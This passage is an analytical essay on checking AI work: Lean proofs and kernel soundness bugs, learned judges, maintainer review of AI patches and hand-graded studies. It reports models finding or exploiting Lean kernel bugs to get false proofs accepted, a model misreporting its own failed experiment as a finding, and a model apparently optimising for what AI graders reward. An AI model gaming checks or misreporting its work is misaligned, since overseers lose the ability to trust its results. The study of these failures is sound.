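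In November 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, proved the easier version in Lean on its own. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, responded in the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that someone familiar with Erdős's problems should first confirm the statement. Bloom then did so, writing that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source, but that it seemed to contribute nothing to the harder version. He thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation.

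Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalisation that went unnoticed until the system found a trivial proof. Bloom's account suggests otherwise. The Lean statement matched a question that Erdős had published, but he may have wanted a different question answered. Comparing the formal and informal texts, as claimcheck does, would have found nothing wrong.

The surprisingly short proof did usefully prompt people to look at the problem again. Systems working on other Erdős problems have exposed faulty statements in the same way. The Lean version of problem 480, for example, required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

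### Judging proofs in ordinary language

Lean's library covers only a small part of published mathematics, so a model that has to write in Lean can't easily build on the rest. Aletheia, a research system from Google DeepMind, writes its proofs in ordinary language instead and uses a learned judge to screen them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran it in December 2025 on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. The judge passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians examined these and reached a definite verdict on 200:

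| Verdict of the mathematicians | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct in the intended sense | 13 | 6.5% |

The other 12 were ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Four of the 13 successes appeared to be new, while solutions to the other nine already existed in the literature.

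The difficulty of the problems explains much of the judge's 68.5% error rate among accepted proofs. If all 488 responses that the judge did not pass were wrong, it rejected 78% of the 625 wrong responses. It still accepted more than two wrong proofs for every correct one, because so few of the responses were correct. Nobody graded the 488, so the judge may also have discarded good proofs. The same scarcity of correct responses limited repeated attempts at hard programming tasks.

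A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 wrong proofs, leaving 63. If the formal statements had repeated the same misreadings, only 13 of those 63 (21%) would have solved the intended problem. That is about three times the judge's rate of 6.5%, but the other 50 proofs would still have been irrelevant.

Careful formal statements might have prevented some of those misreadings. Most arose because Aletheia lacked the conventions that Bloom's site uses and picked another valid meaning of a technical term. Somebody who knew the conventions could have written the right meaning into Lean. A formal statement would not have helped with problem 75. Aletheia solved that non-trivial problem exactly as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then told the team that his formulation was flawed.

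The human grading was not entirely reliable either. Of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original proof for problem 1051, four accepted it, but the fifth objected to a step that appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without proving that they applied. The group debated the objection without reaching agreement, so Feng and colleagues published the output of a different run. Lean would have prevented this dispute, because its kernel would not have accepted the proof until the model supplied the missing step.

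### A false proof that the kernel accepted

In principle, the kernel can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, which he had produced with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, is that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The kernel accepted the proof, which contained none of the placeholders that mark unfinished work.

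Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the failure in a postmortem, which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* excerpts. For certain complicated definitions of data types, the kernel left one component unchecked. An ill-formed expression there made it possible to prove False, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method could also have proved the conjecture it disproved. The fault was in the kernel's code, not in the logic it implements. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the same component. Kumar's proof used custom code to send the definition straight to the kernel.

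On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers produced a fix within an hour, and the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, released it the same day.

The usual protection against such a bug is to run the proof through a second checker that somebody else wrote. The best-known one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof, because of a separate bug that the current version did not have.

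A second checker gives less protection against someone deliberately searching for a false proof that both will accept than against false proofs that turn up at random. If each checker wrongly accepted one random false proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. Someone searching deliberately only needs bugs that one proof can trigger together, however rare each bug is. Kumar's proof passed both checkers by putting an expression that the old nanoda would accept into the place that the kernel did not inspect.

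According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs. Later events favour Breitner's explanation. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), released on 21 August, closed several more ways to prove False, and according to its release notes, OpenAI's internal models found or exploited some of them.

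| Fault in the official kernel | Fixed | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked component in some data types (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | Only in an outdated version |
| Mistakes about which expressions are propositions | 21 August | Yes |
| Verdict on whether two expressions are equal could depend on earlier comparisons | 21 August | No |
| Memory corruption, on computers with at least 18 GB free | 21 August | No |

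The second row is more worrying than the Collatz case because its two checkers had the same weakness. A third checker, lean4lean, shows why it is hard to say how independent any of them are. Its developers derived it from the official kernel, and Lean FRO's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation". It had the Collatz bug, but the Lean FRO believes it does not have the August bug that nanoda shared with the kernel. If that is right, running current versions of both nanoda and lean4lean would have caught all the false proofs whose outcome is known, but neither would have been enough alone.

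The Lean FRO's comparator tool adds a further safeguard by checking a proof against the problem more strictly. It compiles a trusted statement and an untrusted submission separately, and accepts the submission only if it proves the identical statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel again. These rules block a model that changes the theorem or adds an axiom, but they can't protect against a faulty kernel. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release that fixed the Collatz bug, acknowledges that the bug could be exploited even through comparator.

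The Lean FRO now wants checking by several programs to become routine. In its plan for September 2026 to February 2027, it promises a command that rechecks a whole project with every kernel shipped with Lean, including new, independently developed ones. Comparator will be part of the standard distribution. The developers are also adding internal checks that should stop a malformed definition even if an earlier check misses it.

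Two people who work with formal methods have bet $256 on whether these checks will be enough. One expects that within a year an AI-generated proof will pass comparator, attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and take them at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. A misstated theorem would count, as would a bug in Lean. This side argues that developers reward models for producing proofs that the kernel accepts, and that models under such pressure tend to find ways to cheat. The other side also expects more kernel bugs, but doubts that an exploit could stay hidden for long. An exploit usually needs conspicuous code, and an expert can export the finished proof as inert data and inspect it in many ways. For instance, Lean reports an error if someone writes out the malformed definition in the Collatz proof as normal Lean code.

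That defence depends on someone examining the proof. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts within hours, but in a benchmark run with thousands of routine exercises, the kernel's check may be the only one a proof gets. Running several checkers is therefore more important in such a run than for famous problems.

### Short statements with long proofs

The case for machine checking is strongest when people can read a theorem's statement but cannot read its proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the Lean FRO ran the code through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. No referee could have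 checked a proof of that length by reading it, and a learned judge that read all of it would have produced only an opinion about whether it was correct.

The hypothesis itself takes a few lines. It concerns the zeta function ζ(s), which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1. In Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The definition has to exclude s = 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, including at 1, where the zeta function has none.)

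A sceptical reader would also want to check that Mathlib's ζ is the Riemann zeta function, since a wrong definition could make the hypothesis easy to prove. They can do this without studying the definition, because Mathlib contains proofs that its ζ equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a basic theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the complex plane without the point 1 has both properties. Few of the specifications in the previous section could be checked this completely.

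When a research problem uses less standard definitions, someone who knows the subject needs to check its formal statement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures, takes 50 of its Lean statements from an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. An automated pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom compared each of those with the original problem. A model can succeed by proving or disproving a conjecture, and comparator checks the result. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68.

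If a learned judge objects that a proof step in one of those 17 solutions doesn't follow, the developer can recheck the proof with two or three current kernels and overrule the judge if they all accept it. If the judge objects that the Lean statement isn't the question Erdős asked, rechecking the proof won't help, and the developer should take the objection to Bloom.

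## What passing leaves out

A check can match the written task exactly and still cover only part of what somebody wanted. The person who commissions the search program needs the leftmost position of k, but they probably also need it quickly, in code that a colleague can read and change, and without damage to the rest of the system. Tests and specifications for the leftmost position cover none of these other needs. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models reward coding agents, concludes that unit tests cover "only a thin layer of intent".

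Better tests would help with some omissions more than others. A tester could have covered speed, security and effects on other code. Experienced people recognise good style, maintainability and fit with a project, but they rarely write these standards down. Some goals, such as a good analysis or a useful report, have no test that everyone would accept.

### Requirements that nobody tested

Suppose a model repairs the flawed binary search by replacing the line `return mid` with these three:

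```python
while mid > 0 and arr[mid - 1] == k:
    mid -= 1
return mid
```

The program now steps back from whichever copy of k it finds and returns the leftmost position on every sorted array, so it passes any correct test of that requirement. A verifier could certify a Rust version against the faithful specification, because that specification covers only the output. But in a log with a million identical timestamps, the program lands near the middle and steps back about 500,000 times, while a search that keeps halving the range needs about 20 steps. A tester can catch this with one long array and a time limit, once somebody has decided how long the search may take.

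Security is harder to test because it concerns what a program must never do. For example, a website might find a customer's orders by pasting whatever name the visitor types into a database query. A visitor who types a fragment of query language instead of a name can change the query to return every customer's orders. The usual fix is to send the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats it as part of the command. Both versions return the same orders for ordinary names, so both pass functional tests.

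A test that submits such a fragment distinguishes them, but only for that attack. Random tests are unlikely to include a rare dangerous input that an attacker would look for. Developers can get broader protection by using a program that scans the code and rejects any query assembled from pasted text. This scan is also a ground-truth check, and it doesn't depend on anyone guessing the right input, but it will reject some harmless code.

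A change can also damage code that the task never mentions. Rerunning a project's existing tests, as SWE-bench Verified does, catches only the damage that those tests cover.

### What maintainers reject

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, look for more than correct behaviour. Python's standard library already has a function, `bisect_left`, that finds a leftmost position by halving the range. A maintainer might well reject a correct hand-written search and ask for a call to that function instead, a problem that no test of the program's output would reveal.

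METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers reject patches that pass the tests. In a study published in March 2026, it gave 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems to four active maintainers. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the tests.

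The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they usually would, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models, since maintainers normally expect a patch to include tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%, so the model's patches were accepted half as often as the human-written ones. For this calculation, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection.

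On average, the adjusted rate was about 24 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment. The table gives the size of the gap under different choices and how fast it grew from older to newer models, with standard errors in brackets.

| What counts as success with maintainers | Gap (points) | Growth per year (points) |
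|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Acceptance, adjusted, only models that were the best at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Acceptance, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| More than 80% of the way to acceptance, unadjusted | 23.8 (2.0) | 12.3 (4.0) |

The gap is well established for these patches, but its growth is not, because the estimated growth falls below its standard error when METR includes only the models that were the best of their time.

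Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers never accept a patch that doesn't deserve merging. Suppose a share m of a model's patches deserve merging, and maintainers accept 68% of those and a share f of the others. They then accept 0.68m + f(1 − m) of all its patches. If f is zero, dividing by 0.68 gives m. But if maintainers accept one undeserving patch in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% means that m = (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, and dividing by 0.68 would overstate it as 50%. The adjustment would also overstate m if some of the 47 human patches really do fall short of what the projects now expect. But maintainers may have recognised some human patches and accepted them for that reason, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

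Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality: they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other code, and some failed to solve the reported problem. Only code quality is an unwritten standard, so the 24 points measure much more than taste. More tests could have caught the patches that broke other code, and the existing tests were too thin to catch the ones that didn't solve the problem.

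Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do the basic job. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

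METR does not conclude that models can't satisfy maintainers. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would revise a patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study also covers only one benchmark and no models released after late 2025, so the gap could be quite different for current models.

An earlier, smaller METR study, from August 2025, compared tests with code review on 18 tasks. METR's own staff reviewed the code. The tasks were much harder than those in the later study, and the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

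Some unwritten standards can become checks once somebody writes them down. Many projects already use programs that enforce formatting rules, and they could add a rule against hand-written searches. But the standards are hard to know in advance. The Qwen Team points out that people often cannot state everything they expect until an output violates it. In tasks taken from real projects, the intent may also depend on offline discussions or old conventions that the task description leaves out.

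### Work without an agreed test

Even a complete list of conventions would not be enough to test a research plan or a chart. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead graded models on its own staff's work, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each task had a rubric of the points on which Epoch would assess an employee. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the points on average.

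An average of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it, and the points that models met may have been the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A script that checked whether the experiment had run and produced results could easily have passed this work.

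Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, and still produced a chart with too much information in it. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. (Epoch had removed one simpler chart task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average down.)

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. But when graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings.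 Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

So two models can be about equal on benchmarks and far apart on work that people grade by hand. But this result reflects one employer's work and standard, and other measures of professional work favour the other model. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a benchmark of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2. It also scored 5.5 points higher on partial credit in Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. OpenAI chose which results to publish, but which model is better at real work evidently still depends on whose work it is and how it is scored.

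The legal benchmark also shows how a check can cover part of an open-ended task. On its main measure, a model gets no credit for an assignment if it makes a serious factual mistake, for instance by citing a source that doesn't exist. Anyone can look up whether a citation exists, but not whether the argument built on it would persuade a judge in court.

METR has found a similar contrast between kinds of task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models complete half of the tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. They do worse on work that calls for judgment, though they are improving there too. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but METR's staff did not consider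 any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The largest of these hand-graded studies is about business decisions. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had 47 experts write 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. Each question came with a checklist, hidden from the models, of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts graded each answer from six models, which took more than 4,000 hours in total. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric. The best model, Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. On a subset of 33 questions, human experts solved 92.4%.

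That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The experts who wrote the human answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had rewritten each question, about 30 times on average, until a small model's answers met no more than 60% of the checklist. The graders' overall preferences depend less on the checklist. The graders ranked the human answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time, without knowing who had written each one.

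### Whether a judge can fill the gaps

A learned judge can assess qualities that no test covers, such as a patch's style or whether a report buries its main finding. The Qwen Team use a judge that operates web pages in a live browser, because pass-or-fail tests do not cover how the pages look. Such verdicts need to match those of the people whose standards they are supposed to represent.

Results from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, are fairly discouraging. The projects range from architecture and 3D modelling to video and music, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the model's work as at least equal to a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these evaluators with an AI agent that opened the model's and the professional's files in the proper applications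 and inspected them. The developers set the agent's threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had, and then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Minimum share of the judge's acceptances that people would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

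The last column follows from the other two. Even if the judge had accepted everything that people accepted, about 65% of its acceptances of GPT-5.5's work (11.65 of every 17.9) would have been wrong. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), so it could help a developer choose between two models. But it would be a poor guide to whether a client would pay for the work.

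A judge built on a model will often share the weaknesses of the models it grades, and so could miss their faults. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to notice this, and today's agents are poor at operating 3D software.

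Models also have trouble judging plain text, so difficulty with software can't be the whole explanation. In another of METR's tasks, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Results were better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. The automated grader agreed with experts only about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another, according to the Center for AI Safety.

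Strong models may also be good at producing what a judge likes. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That would fit its weaker results with Epoch's human graders, but it is an impression from use, and nobody has tested whether it explains the 17 points.

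Judges can look for gaps in the tests instead of grading the output. The Qwen Team had one inspect each coding task and decide whether its tests matched its instructions. Against human labels, its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81 out of 100. It scored higher, up to 95, on deciding whether the instructions themselves were clear. This kind of review can find a written requirement that the tests ignore, but not one that exists only in an old conversation between maintainers, because the judge can't see that conversation.

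### When the reviewers disagree

A defender of checks could object that human reviewers are unreliable too, since maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. If experts can't agree on what is good, perhaps there is no definite objective that the tests fail to measure.

But unreliable reviewing doesn't explain METR's result. The reviewers did not know which patches came from models, so random harshness would have affected human and AI patches alike. Their disagreement with past merge decisions also seems to have been mostly about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptance. When METR used that looser standard, the models still scored only about half as well as the tests suggested.

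METR's study can't show how much maintainers disagree, because no two of them reviewed the same patch. In the EuroExec study, two experts graded each answer, so their disagreement can be measured. The study measures agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.34 means that two experts order 67% of the pairs alike, compared with 50% by chance.

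| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's stated preferences and the same expert's rubric scores | 0.77 | 89% |
| Two experts' stated preferences | 0.34 | 67% |
| Two experts' checklist results | 0.43 | 72% |
| Judge's and one expert's preferences | 0.47 | 74% |
| Judge's and the experts' average preferences | 0.54 | 77% |

The experts were much more consistent with themselves than with each other, so they were not grading carelessly. They also agreed with each other more when they applied the question author's checklist than when they stated a preference. Writing down what the author wanted reduced the disagreement, but much of it remained.

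The judge, DeepSeek's V4-Pro model, agreed with individual experts more (τ = 0.47) than the experts agreed with each other (τ = 0.34). If each question has one right order and everyone makes independent mistakes, these values imply that each expert orders about 79% of pairs correctly and the judge about 90%, which would make the judge a better grader than a typical expert.

Arnal and colleagues reject that conclusion, arguing that the judge gets its higher correlation by exaggerating the differences between models. On the rubric, the best and worst models were 1.10 points apart in the experts' scores and 1.82 apart in the judge's. Exaggeration can't be the full explanation, because Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change. But a judge that favoured the stronger models on almost every question would match most experts fairly often, and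 it would miss the questions on which a weaker model gave the better answer.

The assumption that there is one right ranking is also doubtful. One expert may care most about legal risk and another about how soon a plan could start. They can then disagree without either being mistaken, and a judge that matches their average may be wrong for both. The right ranking is the one that fits the priorities of the client who asked the question.

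Disagreement between graders matters less for comparing models than for grading a single answer. In the EuroExec study, the ten harshest graders and the ten most lenient ranked the six models in the same order, except that the harsh group could not separate the top two. A developer can therefore learn which model experts generally prefer, even if experts often disagree about a particular answer.

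Some questions about a single output have no answer until somebody decides them. One maintainer may want the search program to call `bisect_left`, while another prefers the hand-written loop because beginners can follow it. If the project adopts a rule, a simple program can enforce it. Until then, a developer has no basis for recording a judge's objection to the loop as the judge's mistake, even if the loop passes every test.

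## Measuring and correcting a judge with checked outputs

A judge can agree with the tests on 95 search programs out of 100 without being able to tell correct programs from wrong ones. If 95 of the programs pass, a judge that accepts everything also agrees with the tests 95 times. It accepts 100% of the correct programs and 100% of the wrong ones, so its Youden's index J is 0. Such agreement may therefore be a poor reason to trust the judge on work that no test can score, as in the fourth premise.

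To score a judge properly, a developer hides the check's results from the judge, then compares how often it accepts outputs that passed the check with how often it accepts outputs that failed. The difference between the two rates is called J.

Average error can also fall when a judge gives no information. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the instructions for a judge rating code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time, and the average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

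### Judges on code that tests have scored

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) provide a baseline from older models in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They started with 460 programming tasks and removed 59 whose reference solution failed the tests and 27 whose tests could be passed by an empty function or one that returned a fixed value. Eight models then judged 2,686 Java and Python functions without running them. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the Java functions that passed their tests and 50% of those that failed, so its J was 0.22. On Python the rates were 46% and 35%, so its J was 0.11.

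The same judge looked much better on planted bugs. Crupi and colleagues took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and made two versions of each, one with a bug and one rewritten to behave the same. On the Python versions, GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the bugs and accepted 64% of the harmless rewrites, which gives a J of 0.61. A developer who tests a judge this way will probably overrate it, because planted bugs may be easier to notice than the mistakes models actually make, and because the judge had already assessed the original functions correctly.

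Newer judges are better. For example, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 had a J of 0.81 in the comparison with Frama-C. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeJudgeBench* that extended reasoning makes a large difference. They gave 26 judges 5,352 pairs of answers to contest problems, with one correct and one wrong answer in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. Every judge without extended reasoning averaged below 60%, including several trained specifically to judge. The best reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82%.

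Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% on roughly the hardest third of the code-writing pairs and 99% on the easy ones. The gap is partly due to Jiang and colleagues classing a pair as hard when leading judges got it wrong. Choosing between two programs is also easier than deciding whether one program is correct. When the judges rated each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied.

A judge's errors depend on its instructions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on correct and buggy programs from three benchmarks. The models mainly erred by rejecting correct code, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. When the prompt asked for an explanation, GPT-4o accepted none of the buggy programs from HumanEval and MBPP, but it rejected more of the correct ones. This strictness is the opposite of GPT-4-turbo's leniency on Java, so a developer can't assume that all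 judges err in the same direction.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added cues to the judge's prompt and left the answers unchanged. A GPT-based judge chose the right answer in 77% of one set of pairs, but in only 63% when the prompt contained a distraction. Accuracy rose when cues favoured the correct answer and fell when they favoured the wrong one. A judge's measured accuracy therefore applies to the particular prompt used in the test.

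J also depends on which model wrote the outputs. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. As the model writing the answers got stronger, judges rejected a much smaller share of its wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of its correct ones. Iyengar found the same weakness in test suites for code. Zhou and colleagues used fairly small models and no programming questions, but if the pattern holds, a J measured on one model's outputs will be too high for a stronger model's.

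### Nine judges with two votes

If judges made different mistakes, a vote would cancel many of them out. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference standard was the majority view of 100 people.

The judges often made mistakes on the same questions. The average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.391. For k judges, the number of independent votes with the same information is

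k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

As k grows this approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so hundreds of similar judges would add almost nothing.

The nine judges' vote was right on 72.0% of the questions. Kohli calculates that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some shared errors could come from ambiguous questions on which people also disagree, but this ambiguity explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when the questions were grouped more finely. Weighting the judges by accuracy didn't help much.

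The best single judge scored 71.8%, about the same as the vote, and on two other datasets it beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But Kohli could identify the best judge only because the reference labels existed. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so a developer without labels would still have done better taking the vote than picking a judge at random. Even so, a unanimous vote is not a substitute for a check.

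### When the check is wrong

So far we have assumed that the check makes no errors. Suppose instead that 50 of 100 outputs are correct, and that the check wrongly rejects 5 of those and wrongly accepts 5 of the 50 incorrect ones. Measured against this check, a perfect judge appears to be 90% accurate because it disagrees with the check on those 10 outputs, while a judge that makes exactly the same 10 mistakes appears to be perfect.

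| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy measured against the check |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong on 10% of each kind, independently of the check | 90% | 82% |
| Wrong on exactly the outputs that the check gets wrong | 90% | 100% |

The judge and the check agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), which gives the 82%. The two imperfect judges are equally good, but their scores differ by 18 points because one makes the same mistakes as the check. That judge even scores higher than the perfect one.

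The tests and the judge could both miss the same flaw in the search program. If neither the tests nor the judge's evaluation covers repeated values, the flawed program passes both, and the developer mistakenly records another case of the judge being right.

The individual error rates become more distorted as models improve. Suppose 90 of the 100 outputs are correct and the check still errs on 10% of each kind. It rejects 18 outputs, 9 correct and 9 wrong. A perfect judge accepts the 9 correct ones, so its measured false acceptance rate is 50%. A developer who sees that figure might discard the judge instead of repairing the tests.

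People can review the outputs on which the judge and the check disagree, as they did for a judge and Math-Verify. But this review misses any errors the judge copies from the check, because the two agree on those outputs. To find shared errors, people also have to review some of the outputs on which the judge and the check agree.

Wahi reports that software in a contract-review system reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions when loading them, and an optimiser then deleted correct compliance rules to match these wrong reference labels. In Wahi's code ratings, people had rated only 15 of the 54 code collections and a model tuned to their ratings had rated the other 39, so agreement with those 39 ratings partly measures whether two models have the same tendencies.

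### Recovering the true rate

Suppose a reliable verdict takes too much work to get for every output, perhaps because an engineer has to study each program for an hour. A developer has the judge's verdicts on thousands of outputs and reliable labels for a hundred, and wants to know what share of all the outputs is correct.

Call that share θ. The judge accepts a share T of the correct outputs and a share F of the incorrect ones, so the share it accepts overall is

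p = Tθ + F(1 − θ) = F + Jθ, where J = T − F.

Solving for θ gives the first correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p − F) / J.

It comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the judge accepts 90% of correct and 20% of incorrect outputs, J is 0.7, and an observed rate of 62% means a true rate of (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 60%. A model that is truly at 30% shows 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 41%. The raw verdicts therefore shrink a gap of 30 points to 21, because J multiplies every difference between models. (J plays a similar part as the strength of the signal when developers train on the verdicts.)

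The other correction, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's acceptance rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample. It doesn't require T or F. Suppose 60 of the 100 labelled outputs are correct, and the judge accepts 54 of those and 8 of the 40 incorrect ones. It accepts 62 outputs when only 60 are correct, so its average error is 2 percentage points. If it accepts 62% of the large set, the corrected estimate is 62 − 2 = 60%.

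Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, but it works whatever pattern the judge's errors follow. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use labels from elsewhere, provided that T and F are the same there. For the model whose true rate is 30%, the Rogan–Gladen estimator with the old T and F correctly gives 30%. Subtracting the old average error of 2 points gives 39%, because the same judge wrongly accepts more outputs when more of them are wrong.

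With m labelled outputs and n others that only the judge has scored, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give these variances (the first is an approximation for large samples):

- Rogan–Gladen: (1/J²) × [p(1 − p)/n + (θT(1 − T) + (1 − θ)F(1 − F))/m]
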